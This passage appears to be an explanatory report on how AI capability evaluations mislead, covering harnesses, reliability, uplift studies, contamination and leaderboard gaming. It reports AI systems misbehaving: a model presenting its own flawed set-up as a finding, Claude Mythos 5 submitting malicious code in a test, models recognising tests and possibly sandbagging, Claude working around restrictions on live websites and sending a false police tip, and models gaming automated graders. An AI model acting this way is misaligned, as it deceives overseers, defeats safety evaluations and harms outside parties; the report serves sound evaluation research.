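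Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65 per cent of the rubric items. Epoch AI would still have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision, so the score does not show that they were two thirds of the way to automation. The models may also have earned their points on the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments.

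In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A competent research assistant would probably have suspected the set-up first. Multiple-choice science questions cannot reveal this sort of mistake, because someone else has designed the experiment and the model only has to interpret it.

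Hong and colleagues give three reasons why results on ordinary benchmarks look better than this. Benchmark makers often compare models with earlier models instead of people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test. The preference for easily graded tasks fits Epoch AI's results, in which the leading models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that needed broader judgement. Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

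The next round came in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's own index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still not meet that standard.

It is unclear how far this extends to other workplaces, because eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small and unusual sample of office work. When the pass mark is set at the level of a good employee, a lot of progress below it can also go unrecorded. Epoch AI dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that work. The 65 per cent is therefore an average over tasks that the models had not yet mastered.

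### Where tests understate ability

Tests can also make a system look weaker than it will be in use. Many benchmarks give a model no calculator, web browser or second attempt, although its users have all of these. Tools and budgets can change a score considerably. For example, the Remote Labor Index results for Fable 5 reflect both a stronger test harness and a newer model.

Tests also tend to leave out teamwork between people and AI. In Epoch AI's trial the models worked alone, which is right for finding out whether they can replace an employee, but most people who use AI at work can correct it. Suppose a report takes an analyst eight hours, and a model's draft fails the rubric but takes three hours to check and repair. The draft still saves the analyst five hours. If checking and repairing it took nine hours, the analyst would lose an hour. The rubric score doesn't distinguish these cases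 because it doesn't measure how long mistakes take to find and fix.

This omission could matter more for dangerous abilities. A model that cannot carry out a whole cyberattack may still help a skilled attacker with the one step they find difficult, and testing the model by itself would miss that.

### Mythos and two kinds of hacking skill

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how benchmark scores and field results can complement each other, and how both can mislead. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it described a leap in hacking skill and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence, treating the skill of finding software flaws separately from that of exploiting known ones.

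The evidence on exploitation is fairly clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had shown the two models as roughly equal, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the tests were nearly saturated. Newer, harder tests showed a gap. In Anthropic's own trials, Mythos Preview could often use a flaw to gain full control over what code a program runs, which earlier models rarely managed.

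No unsaturated benchmark existed for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities on record across 21 notable organisations. It was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it, or about 3.6 times as high, in May. Benchmarks usually lack this kind of real-world evidence, but the increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model, because Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Organisations that suddenly searched several times as hard with an older model might have found a similar number of flaws.

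Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. This is not a very sensitive test either, since those tools had already been used on the code and may have left few flaws to find.

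Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws but its practical advantage over earlier models is uncertain. The improvement probably lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, which would still save people a lot of checking. A fairer comparison would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget. Real-world results are closer than benchmark scores to what people care about, but they are harder to interpret because so much else changes at the same time.

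### Average success and reliability

Even a test made of real tasks usually reports an average, and an average says little about whether anyone can depend on the system. If an agent succeeds at each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, its chance of getting k tasks right in a row is

P = pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and k = 10, this gives 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so an agent that is right nine times out of ten will complete ten tasks without a failure only about 35 per cent of the time.

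| Success on one task | 5 tasks in a row | 10 tasks in a row | 20 tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

An agent needs about 99 per cent success on each task to finish ten in a row 90 per cent of the time. Raising the per-task success rate from 90 to 99 per cent means removing nine out of ten failures, though it looks like a small step on a leaderboard.

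The calculation depends heavily on failures being independent. An agent's chance of completing a run of ten without a failure could be as high as 90 per cent if its failures all occur in the same runs, but could be zero if no run contains more than one. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will also do better than the calculated figure.

Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have studied in more detail how agents fail. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, summarises their results from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether it can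 tell when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much harm its failures do.

The study ran each task five times to measure consistency. Two agents can both average 70 per cent on ten tasks, yet one always solves the same seven while the other has a 70 per cent chance at each. Over five runs, the first would solve seven tasks all five times, and the second would on average solve fewer than two all five times, since 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. A company could use the first agent for its seven tasks and give the rest to people, but it could not divide the work this way with the second, which is equally likely to fail at any of the ten.

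To test robustness, the researchers reworded instructions, changed data formats and simulated technical faults. Agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service timing out, but could fail when the same request was worded differently. Most also could not predict which tasks they would get wrong, so a company cannot count on them to ask for help when they need it.

Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The Princeton University researchers call these findings preliminary because they come from few benchmarks. The findings also don't cover models released in 2026. Faulty test items can also distort the results. On τ-bench, a test of customer service, some answer keys were wrong, so an agent that was confident and correct counted as overconfident. Predictability improved for almost all agents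 once the researchers removed those items.

According to the comment to NIST, 90 per cent accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose output a person reviews, but far too low for a system that acts alone. The severity of failures also matters, and accuracy doesn't measure it: a badly formatted reply and a deleted customer database each count as one failure.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares what people achieve with an AI system to what they achieve without one. Researchers assign people or tasks to the two conditions at random, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the AI. The comparison includes the time users spend checking and repairing the output, which a benchmark does not measure.

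METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in 2025 with sixteen experienced programmers. They worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent. It increased their time by 19 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial used the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown is no guide to the effect of current models. The error in the programmers' estimates is probably the more lasting result, because much of the evidence about AI at work comes from asking people whether it helps.

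Such trials are slow and fairly expensive. METR paid $150 an hour for tasks of about two hours, which comes to roughly $74,000, not counting the researchers' time. The results appeared in July, after newer models had replaced the ones most participants had used.

Safety studies that compare two separate groups need many more people. Suppose 30 per cent of novices can complete a laboratory task with ordinary web search and 50 per cent can with AI. A study needs about 90 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If AI raises success only to 40 per cent, the study needs about 350 in each. A small study that finds no significant uplift is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Researchers also have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, which again raises the question of construct validity.

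Government guidance on these studies is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current US administration's term for all AI.

### Open-world evaluations

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2026 for open-world evaluations, in which an AI system attempts a few long tasks in real, messy settings and people closely study what it did. Epoch AI's tests of its own work are similar, but they use a rubric and a fixed set of tasks.

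The approach suits work that a program cannot grade, and it can show why a system failed. If an agent gets stuck because a website rejects its login, an evaluator who reads the transcript can tell this apart from a planning failure, whereas a benchmark would only record a zero. The evaluator could also help the agent past the obstacle to see what it does next, as long as the report mentions the help.

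Such a test will often be quicker than an uplift study, because evaluators can start it as soon as a model comes out, without recruiting hundreds of participants. It mainly requires expert time. Testing six models on 11 tasks produces 66 pieces of work, and if each takes two hours to judge, one reviewer needs more than three working weeks. Very long tasks also take a while to run, as with the 19-day run on MirrorCode.

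A handful of tasks can show that a system is able to do something, but not how often it will succeed. If a model completed all 11 tasks in a random sample of the work, its true success rate could still be as low as 76 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Open-world tasks are rarely a random sample, since evaluators tend to pick the ones they find interesting. They are also hard to repeat, because websites change and software gets patched, so a second laboratory may be unable to give the next model the same test.

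## How test conditions change a score

A score depends on the test harness as well as the model, and the harness can change which model comes first. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3 per cent with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra on the standard harness.

### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

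ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A model must work out what its actions do and what the goal is, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the benchmark, publishes some of the games and keeps others for its official tests. Because a player has to learn from earlier moves, the score depends heavily on how much of them the harness lets the model retain.

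In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, and OpenAI investigated why the score was so low. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

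OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings from its own products. One retains the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize largely accepted the argument. Its co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. The same article compares OpenAI's 38.3 per cent with the 30.2 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison is unsound because OpenAI's score comes from the public games, while ARC Prize's official score for Opus 5 comes from the non-public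 games, where Sol had scored lower than on the public ones. If the two settings had raised Sol's official score of 7.8 per cent by the same factor as its public score, it would have reached about 22 per cent and still trailed Opus 5.

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses and has published a detailed comparison of them for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's models, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, including compaction and retained reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read. The comparison, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. On games that the model solved with both, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast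 and used 49 per cent fewer tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

The size of the effect varies a lot between newer models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

All but one of these figures come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on results the foundation released in December. The 97.7 per cent for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. It is probably an adapter score, since the entries for the other two models match their adapter scores. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gave Fable 5.2 a slightly lower standard score, 79 per cent, which would still be ahead of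 GPT-6.2 Astra.

With the adapter, all three models nearly saturate the benchmark. With the Standard harness, their scores span 31 points, which seems more useful for ranking them. But some of that spread may reflect how well each model writes notes to itself, rather than how well it learns a new game. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, so the Standard harness tests them in conditions they rarely meet in use. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should be able to solve the games anyway. That is a fair requirement for general intelligence, but the adapter score is probably a better guide to how the models will perform for customers.

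Mixing the two kinds of score also distorts measurements of progress. ARC Prize's list shows 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 in September, a gain of 92 points in under two months. On the Standard harness alone, the gain was about 55 points, and the other 37 came with the change of harness.

### Tools, thinking and safeguards

ARC Prize turns off tools such as code execution by default, but it made an exception for GPT-6 Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of model and tools, because the people who played the games had no code interpreter.

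A harness can also contain its builder's knowledge of the test. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The first score reflects the harness designer's work more than the model's ability, and this is a good reason for Chollet's rule.

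More reasoning usually raises a model's score, but not always. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model with an optional "thinking" mode that makes it reason at length before answering. With the mode on, it scored 7.9 per cent on MATH-500 and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 93 per cent of the problems. With the mode off, which is the default, it scored between 44 and 52 per cent with the same token limit. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports these figures and examines an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited a tiny share of the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The edit raised the score sixfold, from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, but turning thinking mode off raised it about as much, so the rise need not reflect a sixfold gain in mathematical ability.

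Refusals and safeguards can lower a score without any change in what the underlying model can do. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. If the strong model gets a share a of the items right, the weaker one gets a share b right, and the safeguards redirect a share r of all items, then

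score = (1 − r) · a + r · b

provided that the redirected items are about as hard as the rest. With invented values of 80 per cent for a, 40 per cent for b and a quarter of items redirected, the score is 70 per cent. If the system refused those items instead, b would be zero and the score would fall to 60 per cent.

For a customer, the relevant score is 70 or 60 per cent, because it measures the system they are buying. The 80 per cent score is the right one for estimating what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the strong model. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, justify that choice, and describe any attempts to get round the safeguards.

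### Scores over a range of budgets

Two models can also change places when the budget changes. Suppose that model A always solves the same 40 per cent of items and never solves the others, while model B has a 15 per cent chance on every item. If a program can recognise a correct answer, so that one success is enough, B's expected score after k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.15)ᵏ

Model B's score rises from 15 per cent after one attempt to 48 per cent after four and 80 per cent after ten. Model A leads through the third attempt, and B leads from the fourth. A single score would hide this change in ranking, so evaluators should report a curve of scores for different numbers of attempts.

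The same applies to tokens, time and money. For example, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
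| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, the score varies by up to 45 points depending on reasoning effort, but with the adapter it barely changes. An evaluator who studied reasoning effort on only one harness would therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the other. Testing settings one at a time can miss such interactions.

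Surprisingly, maximum effort cost the least on both harnesses, probably because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves. The effort setting is therefore a poor stand-in for budget, and evaluators need to report actual spending. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does this by plotting score against cost and joining the points for each model. Low effort also did worse than none on the Standard harness, though ARC Prize runs each condition only once, so chance may explain some of this.

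Spending limits are test conditions too. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, yet all twelve of these runs cost more. According to the leaderboard's notes, ARC Prize marks a task incorrect when a model does not produce full output. If it had stopped Astra at the cap and marked the unfinished games incorrect, the scores would presumably have been much lower.

Limited time, like a limited budget, can restrict how a model is tested. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because the testing window was short, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, but it might have scored higher at maximum effort, since GPT-6 Astra gained 8 points on the Standard harness between high and maximum effort.

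For safety, it matters most whether a model's score is still rising at the largest budget an evaluator can afford. If it is, an attacker with more money may get further. The International Network points evaluators to work by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in which larger budgets led to higher success rates on cyberattack tasks.

### Comparable grading and comparable generation

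The International Network distinguishes grading from generation in model comparisons. Grading covers the scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. It should always be comparable, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the graders rather than the models. Generation covers the prompts and settings that produce the answers, and how far to standardise it depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A fixed prompt is right for testing how models respond to that prompt, but it may be wrong for finding out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability.

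ARC Prize's two harnesses share a scoring method but generate the answers differently. A common set-up treats every model alike and leaves little room for human ingenuity in the harness, but it can still favour one developer. The Decoder reports that the July dispute centred on whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

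A tailored set-up avoids that problem, but its results depend on how much work goes into elicitation, or getting the best performance out of a model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), by the AI evaluator Apollo Research, predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 54 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, with little elicitation and 87 per cent with a lot. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecasts were 55 and 66 per cent. Apollo thought the gap was probably narrower on Cybench because little work had been done to raise scores there, so a small gain from elicitation may mean only that few people have tried to improve the score.

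Developers know their own models best and can spend months on them, while an outside evaluator may have only days. This gives developers' results an advantage that readers cannot see. Chollet would accept different settings for different developers as long as evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost. That seems right, though evaluators should also report the hours spent on elicitation, which the cost of a run does not include.

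The better set-up depends on how the score will be used. A company choosing a product should look for a test with the settings and price it would actually use, while judging dangerous capabilities requires a tailored set-up. A common set-up kept the same for years is best for tracking progress, even if it underrates some models. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra, serves all these users but roughly doubles the cost.

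### Elicitation step by step

Part C.1.2 of the International Network's July 2026 guidance treats elicitation as an experiment in which evaluators change the test protocol step by step so that it measures the ability better. To measure reliability in ordinary use, evaluators should bring the model to the level its users would see rather than aim for the highest possible score.

Evaluators first divide the items into three sets. They test an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items by hand to see how the model behaves. They then compare prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the items. The remaining 20 to 30 per cent form the evaluation set, which evaluators should not look at until they have finished tuning. They run the final test on the evaluation set and report that score.

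The guidance describes tuning and testing on the same items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts that would each average 60 per cent in the long run, with chance moving each result by about 4 points. The best of the 20 will score about 67 per cent on average. The extra 7 points are due to luck and would disappear on new items, so reporting the best score would overstate the model's performance.

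The split leaves small benchmarks with few problems for evaluation. FrontierMath's Tier 4 has 48 problems, so an evaluation set of 20 to 30 per cent would contain only 10 to 14. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. Very large benchmarks can therefore use a smaller share for tuning, but this doesn't help tests made of a few very hard problems.

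With the sets in place, evaluators revise the prompt, either by hand or with a language model that suggests improvements. They might clarify an instruction or switch to a format that the model being tested handles better. The Princeton researchers found that agents could fail when the same request was worded differently, so these changes can matter a great deal. The evaluators should record each change, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings they rejected. Without that record, outsiders cannot judge whether the final set-up was a fair test.

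Scores also depend on settings that influence how the model writes its answers, such as temperature and reasoning effort. Setting temperature to zero does not make the output fully repeatable, partly because of how the provider groups requests into batches. More reasoning effort generally improves results, especially in advanced mathematics, but costs more. Evaluators should also record which company hosts the model and whether its safeguards are on.

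Finally, evaluators decide how many items to use, how many times to run each, and how to combine and grade the attempts. When a language model does the grading, the guidance suggests evaluators consider several graders or rubrics and measure how often they agree.

These steps make elicitation more honest, but they set no minimum effort and no rule for when to stop. One team might try five prompts and another five hundred, and both could be following the guidance. The guidance also leaves agents outside its formal scope. It notes that many of the practices apply to them, but it does not settle how to build a harness for a test like ARC-AGI-3. The Network plans further guidance with particular attention to agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

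### Models that recognise a test

Good elicitation removes obstacles in the set-up, but a model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. It may even deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Recognising a test does not imply sandbagging, since the model can still do its best.

There is good evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often correctly identified alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes what happened when UK AISI replayed the scenario with other models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs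 more often stated that they were being tested. The lower attack rate may therefore reflect better behaviour, recognition of the test, or both. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attack rate, which counts against the idea that it attacked only because it treated the target as fictional.

The evidence on sandbagging is thinner. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns users about sandbagging in GPT-6.2 Astra, but this is a commentator's overall judgement of the model rather than a measured rate.

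Nobody has a reliable general figure for how often models recognise tests. Evaluators can count the transcripts in which a model mentions being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The International Network describes measuring this unstated recognition as an open research problem. It advises evaluators to report any recognition that appears in the transcripts and discuss how it might affect the results.

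This uncertainty weakens any upper bound on ability. Suppose a model would succeed in a share a of runs if it always did its best, but in a share q of runs it recognises the test and fails deliberately. The observed score is

s = a · (1 − q)

so the true ability is s / (1 − q). An observed score of 30 per cent means an ability of 33 per cent if q is 10 per cent, 60 per cent if q is half, and 100 per cent if q is 70 per cent. Transcripts supply only a minimum for q. An evaluator who cannot rule out large values of q cannot rule out high ability either, and a score of zero would fit any level of ability at all.

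Safety cases usually rest on a model failing tests, so they need separate evidence that the model was not holding back. Evaluators could, for example, remove signs that the model is being tested and see whether its score changes.

### Realism and containment

The most direct way to remove those signs is an open-world evaluation, which uses live websites and real software. But the model's mistakes then have real consequences. In UK AISI's test, the project received the malicious code, although the institute says no harm resulted.

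In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune described a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

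Suspending live internet access is sensible as a safety measure, but it changes the test conditions. An agent may score lower because it can't look up a manual or download a tool, or higher because it no longer runs into broken pages and failed logins. Anthropic's internal results from before and after the suspension are therefore not directly comparable for tasks that used the internet.

Evaluators can replace some of what is missing with stored web pages and simulated services. Stored pages are probably good enough for a task like reading software documentation. They work less well when the outcome depends on how other people respond, such as when an agent negotiates with a supplier or asks a project's maintainer to accept a change. Simulations also tend to be less detailed than real services. A simulated company website may have only four pages, or an inbox may contain only relevant messages,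 and a capable model may notice. Customers will give the released model live access, so it may first encounter fully realistic conditions on their systems.

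## Leaked, faulty and gamed tests

A score can be wrong even when evaluators run a test as its makers intended. One example is SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of whether AI can repair software. It contains 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and hidden tests check that its change fixes the bug without breaking anything else. OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by cleaning up an older benchmark. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the answers in training, and many of the hidden tests rejected correct work.

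### Leaked items

The bug reports, human fixes and release notes are all public, and many developers train their models on these same projects, so test items can leak into the training data unintentionally.

OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

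OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the official repair for each task and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models reproduced the official repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's identifier.

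This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't measure how much the leaks raised scores. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, so recall could have added about six points on those tasks alone. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months.

Comparing scores on old and new items is another way to estimate the effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but only 39 per cent on the version that OpenAI built from recent software flaws. Some of that 61-point gap may be contamination, but the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. Testing a second model whose training ended before either set became public would help to separate the two. For example, if the newer model scores 90 per cent on old items and 60 on new ones, while the earlier model scores 50 and 35, the earlier model's 15-point drop is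 due to difficulty alone. Contamination would then explain about 15 points of the newer model's 30-point drop. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is only roughly true at best.

The effect of contamination evidently varies a lot between tests. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 Pro did no better on the problems OpenAI had access to than on the ones it didn't, so evaluators cannot just subtract a standard amount from every score.

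### Faulty items and graders

OpenAI also audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 tasks, the hidden tests were too narrow and required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description never mentioned. For example, one task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three. The remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

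The 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3, a strong model, had trouble with them. Even so, the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If none of them were solvable from the information given, a model working only from that information could score at most 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the record at the time. The audit would also have missed most tests that are too lenient, since o3 would usually have passed them.

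Faulty tasks do more harm when their answers have leaked, because a weaker model can then rank first. Suppose model A solves 90 per cent of the 418 remaining tasks and none of the faulty ones, for a score of 75 per cent. If model B solves 85 per cent of the 418 but also reproduces memorised answers to 31 faulty tasks, it scores 77 per cent.

Three experts had reviewed every problem when OpenAI made the benchmark, so these faults survived a fairly careful check. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "flawed" and reports running only the 484 tasks that work on its own systems. This makes its scores slightly harder to compare with others. A model that solves 400 of the 484 tasks scores 82.6 per cent, but it could score from 80.0 to 83.2 per cent on all 500.

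OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where its probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination. That deals with contamination, but the hidden tests in a new benchmark also need their own audit for faults.

### Picking the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena users see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. There is no answer key, and a formula similar to the one for chess ratings turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a handful of developers could test many private variants of a model there and keep the results to themselves. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

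The best of many equally good variants owes part of its score to luck, just like the best of 20 equally good prompts. If luck typically moves a score by σ points, the expected score of the best of k equal variants is

true score + c(k) · σ

where c(k) is the average maximum of k random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. For a model that meets evenly matched opponents, σ is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes.

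| Equal variants tested | Expected inflation, 500 votes each | Expected inflation, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 9 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 24 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 31 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 35 points | 14 points |

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the Arena's operator, LMArena, put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the table's 14. It also rejected the claim that private testing can add 100 points, because that number came from a simulation whose spread *The Leaderboard Illusion* had chosen. LMArena seems right about the size of the effect. An advantage of 14 points means winning about 52 per cent of votes against an otherwise equal opponent, so it matters mainly when the leading models are close together.

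LMArena adds that the bias fades as new votes come in. That is true, but if the old votes still count, 60 per cent of the bias remains after 2,000 new votes are added to 3,000 old ones. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Discarding the votes from before the release would remove the bias at once.

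The paper also claimed that the same model, submitted twice, could get quite different scores. LMArena replied that the two scores in question, 1,069 and 1,054, were within each other's margin of error. That is correct, but chance differences this large are also why submitting many variants is worthwhile.

The programmer Simon Willison complained that the Arena's first response ignored this kind of cherry-picking, and that withholding scores hides useful information about how well developers are doing. If LMArena published the number of variants behind each score, readers could at least estimate the inflation.

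The paper also criticises the unequal sharing of Arena data. It estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7 per cent. In one experiment, training on such data improved results by up to 112 per cent. LMArena objects that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the real leaderboard. The concern is still reasonable, because a developer with a lot of Arena data can learn what its voters like. That would produce a real and lasting rise in the model's score, but perhaps no improvement at anything else.

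### Shortcuts that the grader accepts

Models can also get a high score by cheating. CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, even if the model breaks no explicit rule and doesn't intend to deceive. In Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, where a model finds the answer during the test, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. CAISI searched its old transcripts and found both.

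| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of transcripts in which it produced a success |
|---|---|---|
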